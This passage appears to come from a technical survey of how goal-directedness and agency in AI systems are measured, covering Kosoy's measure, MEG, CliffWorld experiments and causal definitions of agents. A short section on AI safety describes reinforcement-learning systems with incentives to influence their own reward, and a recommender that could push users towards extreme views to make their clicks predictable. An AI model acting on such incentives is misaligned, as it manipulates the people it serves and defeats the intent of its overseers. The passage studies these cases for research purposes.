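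This only works if the random draw favours simple policies. A comment on *PreDCA*, an account of Kosoy's plan for getting an AI to learn its user's values, explains why. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, a heater that stays on for a million steps would have a probability of 2^−1,000,000. The goal "always heat" might take 20 bits to describe, so the heater would score almost a million. When simple policies are more probable, the policy "always heat" has a probability of about 2^−20, and the score falls to about zero.

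*PreDCA* also uses these quantities to infer which goal a system has:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[π′ does at least as well as π].

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the expression inside g′ with the beliefs held fixed, so the most probable goal is the one with the highest score. Another comment on the post describes the drawback that people may promote happiness in a rich sense about as well as they promote certain chemical states in the brain. If the chemical states are easier to specify, the formula identifies them as the human goal.

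### How high the score can go

A computable policy's score, g, cannot be much higher than the length of its description, so Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the description that contribute to the policy's agency. A machine with n internal states scores at most on the order of n log n, so simple thermostats score near zero. Random behaviour can also take many bits to describe, but Kosoy conjectures that it rarely scores highly, presumably because few random policies serve any short goal well.

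Kosoy's measure depends less on the observer's language than an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which takes the reward as given. Changing the language that defines K alters g by at most a constant. That constant may be hundreds of bits, in which case a thermostat's score of five is uninformative, but a score of a million would barely change.

The 900 bits is the least certain figure in the mouse's table. The ceiling on agency in Orseau and colleagues' definition also applies here. If a general planner takes c bits, the planner and goal together take 50 + c, so the score can't exceed c. Formally, g avoids this ceiling because no program can plan perfectly under a Solomonoff prior. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans perfectly and has an infinite score, but real programs can only approximate it.

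However, a comment on Kosoy's post argues that a short program can specify an extremely good approximation by allowing an enormous amount of computation, for example with the fast-growing Ackermann function. A very powerful optimiser could then have a low score. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and described the version without computing limits as a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts computation. Kosoy had sketched one that is a weighted sum of a program's length, its memory use and, much as in the speed prior, the logarithm of its computing time. The weights are another choice for the observer to make.

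Calculating g would also require searching every utility function and every language. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this search by measuring how well one stated goal predicts the system's actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* replaces description length with sparsity, treating a reward function as simple if it rewards only a few transitions. Its experiments used 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. Simple classifiers could distinguish optimal policies from random ones, mostly by checking whether a policy stays in the same state. They could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for arbitrary rewards, the comparison that isolates simplicity. A graph neural network did learn this distinction in a taxi-driving game, but tests on other kinds of policies were inconclusive.

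### Separating the goal from the planning

Kosoy's measure assumes that a system tries to maximise its utility, but people often make systematic mistakes in pursuing their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore describe a person by two unknowns: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

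Even an observer who already knows the environment and the complete policy π, and so can learn nothing from further observation, cannot rule out any reward function. This is because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns π. An AI that tries to serve the person without further assumptions also risks high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best achievable value. Whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

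Armstrong and Mindermann use three degenerate pairs to show why the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest pair, fails. They define R_π(s, a) as 1 if the system takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. For any planner p, they define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R).

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, p_g: take the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | The system wants to do exactly what it does |
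| Indifferent, p_π: follow π whatever the reward | 0 | The system wants nothing |
| Anti-greedy, −p_g: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | The system always does what it least wants |

All three planners fit a thermostat that heats a cold room. The greedy planner heats because heating has reward 1 and switching off has reward 0. The indifferent planner heats because its policy is to heat in the cold. The anti-greedy planner heats because heating has reward −1, the lowest available.

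None of these degenerate pairs is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces π, and a short program can then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these conversions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "reasonable" if it keeps c low. This condition is necessary because somebody could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0 and makes all the others very long.

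They also prove that reversing any compatible pair, to give (−p, −R), changes its complexity by at most c bits. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a competent chess player who wants to win from one who wants to lose and plans in exactly the wrong way. This holds even if the correct pair is among the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that the pair people would consider reasonable is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order in which questions are asked. On this view, specifying the reasonable pair takes a lot of information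 that the policy doesn't contain.

### What Kosoy's measure has to assume

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behaviour can reveal a utility function. The measure excludes their degenerate pairs. The greedy pair corresponds to the made-to-fit goal, which adds as many bits of complexity as it gains in optimisation. The indifferent pair's zero reward makes every policy equally good, and in the anti-greedy pair the system does as badly as possible by its own reward. In both cases, any policy does at least as well as the system's, so the first term is close to zero. A chess player's supposed goal of losing fails in the same way, since very simple programs can lose at chess.

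Two features of the measure make this possible. Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal from that of the policy, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest description of planner and reward together. More importantly, Kosoy allows only one kind of interpretation, in which the system maximises expected utility, perhaps imperfectly, given beliefs that favour simple worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it concerns what counts as rational and observation alone cannot establish it. Their theorem therefore still stands, and Kosoy avoids it by making the kind of extra assumption they say is needed.

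The assumption is most doubtful for systematic mistakes. Suppose a strong chess player never castles. The player may want to win and have a blind spot, or may want to win without castling. Adding "without castling" to the goal might lengthen its description by ten bits, and a program that plays equally well without castling might be about ten bits longer than one that is free to castle. The two interpretations then have almost the same score, and changing the language in which the goals and programs are written could reverse their ranking.

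Even an agent's ideal policy does not fully determine its goal. Kosoy expects no canonical utility function for a rock, but conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be locally equivalent, differing only in scale and by a constant. A reader's question led Kosoy to a counterexample. If an ideal agent's utility function is changed to zero for every history that follows some action the agent never takes, the agent's policy is still optimal under the new function, even though the two functions represent different goals.

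## Predicting behaviour from a goal

Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict what it will do, because the system may pursue the goal well or badly. A mouse that wants cheese might go straight to it every time, or take a wrong turn on one trip in five. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this in a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a given goal, the observer works out how a system would behave at every level of success, from the best possible to the worst. The observer then picks the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and calculates how much better this prediction is than a blind guess. MEG builds on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and measures how much it helps.

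### The most random policy at each level of success

MEG applies to a causal model in which the observer has marked some variables as decisions and added a utility function U. Many different policies can have the same expected utility. For each level that some policy can achieve, the observer keeps only the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that chooses most randomly. These policies form a set Π_U, and the score of a system with policy π is

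MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |D| is the number of options. ln π′(D | Pa_D) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the option the system took, and ln(1/|D|) is the score of a uniform guess. E_π averages over the situations and actions that the system produces. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

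Predicting with the most random policy stops the observer from adding assumptions that the goal does not support. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese four times out of five. It might always succeed when the cheese is on the left and often fail when it is on the right, but the goal of getting cheese gives no reason to expect this. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) also proved that predicting with the most random policy that fits the known constraints minimises the worst-case loss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happens.

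For a single decision, every policy in the set has the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

π′(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]).

Here d is an option, s is the situation, and β is a number called the rationality parameter. If β is zero, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the policy puts more and more probability on the best option. If β is negative, the worst option is the most likely. The observer therefore only has to find the β that best predicts the behaviour.

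### Scoring a mouse

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

A Boltzmann policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats, out of a possible 0.69. The same calculation for other mice gives:

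| Goes towards the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% of the time | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Always | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Over 100 trials, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time provides about 19.3 nats of evidence, or odds of more than 200 million to 1. The probability that a mouse choosing by coin toss would reach the cheese at least 80 times in 100 is below e^−19.3, or about four in a billion. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is also minus the logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well by chance, but he applied it to outcomes rather than predictions.

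Under a Boltzmann policy, the log-probability of an action is β times its expected utility, minus a term that does not depend on the action. The only property of the system that affects its score for a known goal is therefore the expected utility it achieves. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time and scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the goal of getting cheese does not help predict it.

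A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by simple reflex scores the full 0.69. A thermostat that encounters only cold and hot rooms also scores 0.69 if the goal is a comfortable temperature. MEG, like the measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, uses chance as its baseline, so a high score doesn't rule out an equally good mechanical description.

### Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

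MEG adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Ziebart and colleagues developed. People and other demonstrators make mistakes, so their behaviour may not be exactly optimal for any reward function except trivial ones. The method therefore treats departures from the best action as random mistakes.

The observer first chooses features of the behaviour, such as travel time, distance and tolls for a driver. The method then looks for the most random policy whose average total for each feature matches the demonstrator's. This policy is a Boltzmann policy, extended to sequences of decisions, for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. If the model's trips are slower than the driver's, the algorithm raises the penalty on travel time, and it repeats this kind of adjustment until all the totals match. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement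 Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a policy that matches all the totals earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

"Causal" means that the entropy of each action is calculated from only what the agent knew at the time. Maximising the entropy of entire histories instead would also reward unpredictable events in the environment. According to Gleave and Toyer, this would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

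Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter hovering task. They recorded five 100-step flights by a good controller with noise added to its actions. An older method, which looks for costs that would make the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The entropy method learned costs whose optimal controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true costs, and often did better.

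MEG measures how far a system pursues a given goal. The observer puts the goal's utility function into the Boltzmann formula and searches for the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. If β were fixed at 1, the result would depend on the units of utility. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities from ±1 to ±2 would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same change would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than predicting by coin toss. When the observer searches over β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction unchanged. The given utility function also doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features.

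### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of MEG:

- *Scale invariance.* Replacing U by aU + b does not change the score, for any a other than zero.
- *Bounds.* The score lies between zero and the sum of ln |D| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum.
- *No score without influence.* If the decisions have no causal effect on anything that the utility depends on, the score is zero.

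The upper bound grows with the number of decisions. It is 0.69 nats for one choice between left and right, and 27.7 nats for a route of 20 moves with four options each. A longer task gives a system more opportunity to show that it is pursuing a goal, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Because *a* can be negative, a policy that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that never goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Kosoy's measure, by contrast, gives no credit for doing as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a simple correction, making the score negative if the policy does worse than a random one. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness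 of Large Language Models* (2025) can be negative in this way.

When the goal is unknown, the observer can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. One natural class is all utility functions over a chosen set of target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer only has to consider whether the mouse prefers to get it, prefers not to, or is indifferent.

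The target variables sometimes have to include the system's instructions. Suppose a robot receives a request for a red or a blue block, with equal probability, and always brings the right one. If the only target variable is the colour of the delivered block, the robot scores zero, because no fixed preference between red and blue predicts its choices. If the target variables also include the request, the robot scores 0.69, because a preference for blocks that match the request predicts every choice.

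### Goals that serve other goals

An agent that wants one thing often has reason to control another that leads to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that under a certain condition, the agent will appear to want the intermediate thing at least as much as the final one. If the decisions D affect the target T only through some variables S, and S also screens off every other connection between D and T, then

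MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The proof converts any utility function of T into one of S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Suppose a mouse wants to be full, and will be full with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.2 if it doesn't. If being full is worth 1 and being hungry is worth 0, the converted utility function gives 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.2 to missing it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both predict the same behaviour. Another utility function of S may predict the mouse's actual behaviour better, which is why the theorem states an inequality.

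MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the agent wants them for their own sake. The theorem also means that an observer doesn't have to wait for distant consequences. An agent that pursues a goal for next week must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, if everything relevant to next week passes through that state.

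The screening-off condition is essential. A heating controller that senses the weather affects the room's temperature only by turning a heater on or off. But the weather influences both the controller's decision and the room's temperature, so the heater's state doesn't screen off one from the other. The controller turns the heater on in winter and off in summer, so it may score zero for the goal of having the heater on but highly for the goal of a comfortable room.

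### The CliffWorld experiments

For sequences of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policies with an algorithm called soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last step, as the usual method for finding optimal actions does. Instead of assuming that the agent will take the best action at each later step, it uses a smoothed maximum:

(1/β) ln Σ_d exp(β Q(d)),

where Q(d) is the value of option d. As β grows, this approaches the ordinary maximum. The algorithm then adjusts β until the model earns the same expected utility as the system, because the prediction is best at that point. If the goal is unknown, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well. It may settle on a utility function that is not the best available, so in general it finds only a lower bound on the true score.

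The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one extra square towards the cliff. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy's goal-directedness both for this known reward and for an unknown utility function of the agent's position.

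One experiment used policies that take a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise:

| ε | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But even at ε = 0.1, the unknown goal scores more than ten times as high as the goal the policy was pursuing. This is probably because MEG models behaviour with a Boltzmann policy, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. A utility function that penalises the cliff less can therefore predict their mistakes better. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness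 in Language Model Agents* that inverse reinforcement learning has a similar weakness when its model of behaviour is wrong.

In the other experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal became easier. MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal region from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each:

| Squares in the goal region | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
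| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. When more policies do well at a task, success is weaker evidence that a system is trying to do well. The unknown-goal score hardly changes, because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident and predicts the route better than the actual reward does.

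With a single goal square, the unknown goal scores 34.3, lower than the known goal's 37.8. If the neural network could represent the true reward, the best unknown goal would score at least as high as the known one, so the algorithm probably did not find it. In the wider regions, the goal that predicts best is not the one the policy was optimised for. A high unknown-goal score therefore shows that some goal predicts the system well, but not that it is the goal the designers specified.

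### What the observer has to supply

MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the target variables include the system's own actions, the triviality problem returns. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for getting cheese but the full 0.69 for turning right. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class of utility functions is rich enough. For this reason, they think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. To avoid the triviality problem, they let the observer leave actions out of the target variables, whereas Kosoy penalises complicated goals.

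Leaving too much out of the target variable causes the opposite error. Suppose there is cheddar on one side of the mouse and brie on the other, and the mouse always goes to the brie. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, its score is zero, because it would get cheese in either direction. If the variable records the kind of cheese, the score is 0.69. A low score may therefore mean only that the observer chose the wrong variable.

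The observer also needs access to the system's environment, not just a recording of the system's behaviour, because the calculation depends on what other policies would have achieved, and the observer has to be able to run them. The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may be intractable in environments with many variables.

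Finally, a score applies only to the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move could receive completely different scores if that move takes one into a maze and the other into an empty corridor. A goal that predicts behaviour well in the maze may also fail elsewhere, for example if the mouse was following a yellow colour that happened to coincide with cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate such spurious goals from true ones.

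Even a correctly identified goal may not predict behaviour in new conditions, because the prediction also depends on what the system believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is known, and it has learned the exact effects of both treatments on its patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper constructs two models of the disease that agree on all the original data. In one, treatment A gives a good result for 80% of the new patients and treatment B for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% for A and 80% for B. An observer who has only seen the AI treat its original patients cannot tell which model it has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

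An observer can still sometimes rule out a choice in the new conditions, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact criterion for when this is possible. The criterion is more likely to be met if the new conditions were already common in the original data. The result assumes that the system optimises its known goal according to its beliefs, so the limits on prediction could be even tighter for less competent systems.

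### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, raise several objections to MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Some are doubts about how finely to specify a goal and about probing a network for one. The rest use variations of the mouse example.

In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and wandering at random is an optimal way to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive and makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But by the theorem about influence, every such agent scores zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

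Mice in a grid without cheese all have a MEG score of zero. If MEG measures evidence, this is the right result, because nothing a mouse does there can affect whether it gets cheese, so its failure to get any is no evidence about whether it wants some. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese. A hungry mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese behind the next wall may search systematically, but its score is still zero because expected utility depends on the real environment and not on the mouse's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues' agents, by contrast, can act on false beliefs. To find out whether a mouse wants cheese, an observer using MEG would have to put cheese in some of the grids and see whether the mouse finds it.

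In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is as good as any other available to it. The upper bound alone handles this case, because a system with only one option can score at most ln 1, which is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may already cover the stone, and present the example mainly as a step towards a harder case.

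In the harder case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse still influences its route, so Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem applies. It may not apply as stated, because the causal graph can contain a path from the mouse's decision to its utility, but the argument behind the theorem still works. If all routes have the same utility, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, so the score is again zero.

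If the observer instead chooses the mouse's route as the target variable, a mouse that always falls in from the left can score above zero. The answer therefore depends on how the observer describes the situation, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue. But the two descriptions concern different goals, falling into the black hole and falling into it from the left, and the mouse's behaviour is evidence only for the second.

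### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation puts two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle and the usual formula for the joint probabilities no longer applies. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring goal-directedness then becomes intractable. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they point out that the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

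The cycle comes from how the example is set up. If the mice decide at the same moment, neither can see the other's decision before making its own. If they take turns, each can respond only to the other's earlier moves, and all the arrows point forwards in time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard graphs for games with several agents, in which the events themselves never form a cycle. Cycles can appear only between the players' decision rules, when the best rule for each player depends on the other's. Once all the rules are fixed, the game becomes an ordinary probabilistic model.

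MEG scores the policy that a mouse actually has, so the observer does not need to find an equilibrium. To score one mouse, the observer can treat the other as part of the environment. Ziebart and colleagues do the same to model one agent in a group, since the problem reduces to the single-agent one when the other agents' policies are given. They note that inferring every agent's policy at once removes the mathematical structure that guarantees a best solution, so they update one agent at a time, which may not find the best solution.

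Treating the other mouse as part of the environment also makes the score depend on how that mouse behaves. Suppose two holes each contain a piece of cheese, and two mice get nothing if they choose the same hole. If the other mouse always goes left, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. If the other mouse chooses at random, both holes are equally good, so the mouse that always goes right scores zero, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

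## Testing whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects

If one mouse always goes left, a second mouse that always goes right gets cheese every time. The second mouse may go right because the first doesn't take the cheese there, or it may go right whatever the first does. An experimenter can test this by training the first mouse to go right and letting the second see this over many trials. If the second mouse then switches to the left, its behaviour depends on where it can get cheese.

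Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock in the pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe. Unlike the compression test, the definition also works for a system that makes only one choice between two options.

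### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse has to choose without knowing where it is. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

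- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The same calculation gives the best choice in other conditions:

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

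Moving most of the cheese to the left changes the mouse's best choice from right to left, as does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. An informed mouse would change its rule in either case. Going right is still best if both changes happen at once, because they cancel out, or if the cheese only becomes somewhat less likely to be on the right. A failure to adapt is therefore evidence against agency only if the experimenter has changed the world enough to change the best policy.

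The mouse also needs a way to learn about the change. To represent this, the paper uses two kinds of variable. *Object-level* variables describe what happens in a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism* variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

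The mouse can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism because it lasts for many trials, whereas an intervention on an object-level variable affects one trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy. For example, if the experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it in the left square, the mouse will probably miss the cheese on that trial and has no opportunity to choose differently.

A *mechanised causal graph* shows both kinds of variable. At the object level, arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and then to the cheese. Between the mechanisms, arrows run the other way, from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's policy, because the policy depends on what the choice will lead to.

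### From experiments to agents

To draw this graph, an experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. This shows that the mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them the mouse cares about for its own sake. Further experiments settle that by disconnecting parts of the world:

| Change | What the experimenter disconnects | Does the policy change? |
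|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves | Nothing | Yes |
| The cheese moves | The mouse's position from its choice | No |
| The ice gets slipperier | Nothing | Yes |
| The ice gets slipperier | Getting the cheese from the mouse's position | No |

The mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice no longer affects its position, and no reason to respond to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. So the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

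Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if it passes two tests. It must remain when the experimenter disconnects the outcome from everything it affects, and it must disappear when the experimenter disconnects the choice from everything it affects. The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes both tests, but the arrow from the ice fails the first. A second algorithm then labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

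The paper proves that this procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected with one another and not with any other agent's.
- Every agent acts optimally after every intervention on a mechanism.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise an indifferent mouse might switch sides for no reason and appear to be adapting.
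- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The assumption about terminal arrows means that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. The claim that everything that adapts in this way is an agent is therefore a definition, not a result of the theorem, and it needs its own defence. The assumption of optimality is also too strong for real mice and firms. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds every decision but may also report decisions that aren't there. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a system that fails to adapt may not have learned of the change. If the system is a person, the experimenter can just tell them about it.

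The paper gives two examples in which the assumption about connections fails. If a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects only somebody else's utility. For example, carrying out a threat may hurt only the other party, but being known to carry out threats changes what the other party does.

### Two uses in AI safety

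In a common design for reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts the reward for each. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for going right and 3 for going left, so the actor goes right. An experimenter then changes the world so that going right gives a reward of only 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still goes right, because it relies only on those predictions. If the critic can adapt, it lowers its prediction for going right to 1, and the actor then goes left. The algorithms identify two agents, a critic whose goal is to predict rewards accurately and an actor whose goal is to take the action with the highest prediction.

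Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether causal diagrams can reliably show what an AI system has an incentive to influence. A diagram with the critic as the only agent seems reasonable but wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. The experiments rule out that diagram because they identify the actor as an agent too. They also support a coarser diagram in which the actor and critic are one agent with an incentive to influence both the world and its reward.

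The other case is a system that recommends content, which might push people towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Their diagram seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

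Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the data, and therefore the model's predictions and the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how its content influences people, which the researchers treat as a sign that the influence is goal-directed. The original diagram couldn't show this because it left out how the developers produced the model.

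### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat that has already been built will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

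The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a policy on the icy grid and then freezes it, the policy will keep going right even after the cheese has moved, and will then succeed only 30% of the time. Retraining it would produce a policy that goes left, so the training process is an agent, although the frozen policy in general is not.

By contrast, a thermostat can get the maximum MEG score for keeping a room comfortable. The two results are compatible because MEG concerns behaviour in the present environment, while the causal test concerns what would happen in a different one. An AI system with a frozen policy may still pursue a harmful goal very competently in conditions like those of its training. Kenton and colleagues accept that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the system's creation process in the analysis. They consider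 it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

Including the creation process makes the definition very broad. The combination of a doorstop and the person who chose it counts as an agent, though the doorstop alone does not, because the person would have chosen a different doorstop for a different door. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find it odd to count a system plus its history as an agent.

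In the same discussion, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it desires to save its queen. Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. He counts people as proper agents but thinks the ant probably isn't one. He describes these thoughts as half-developed.

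Another way to deal with these cases is to measure how fast a system adapts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. They suggest measuring this speed, along with how much performance the system loses and the range of changes it can handle. A thermostat adapts only as fast as its manufacturer redesigns it, while a mouse adapts within a number of trials.

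### Language models that adapt within a conversation

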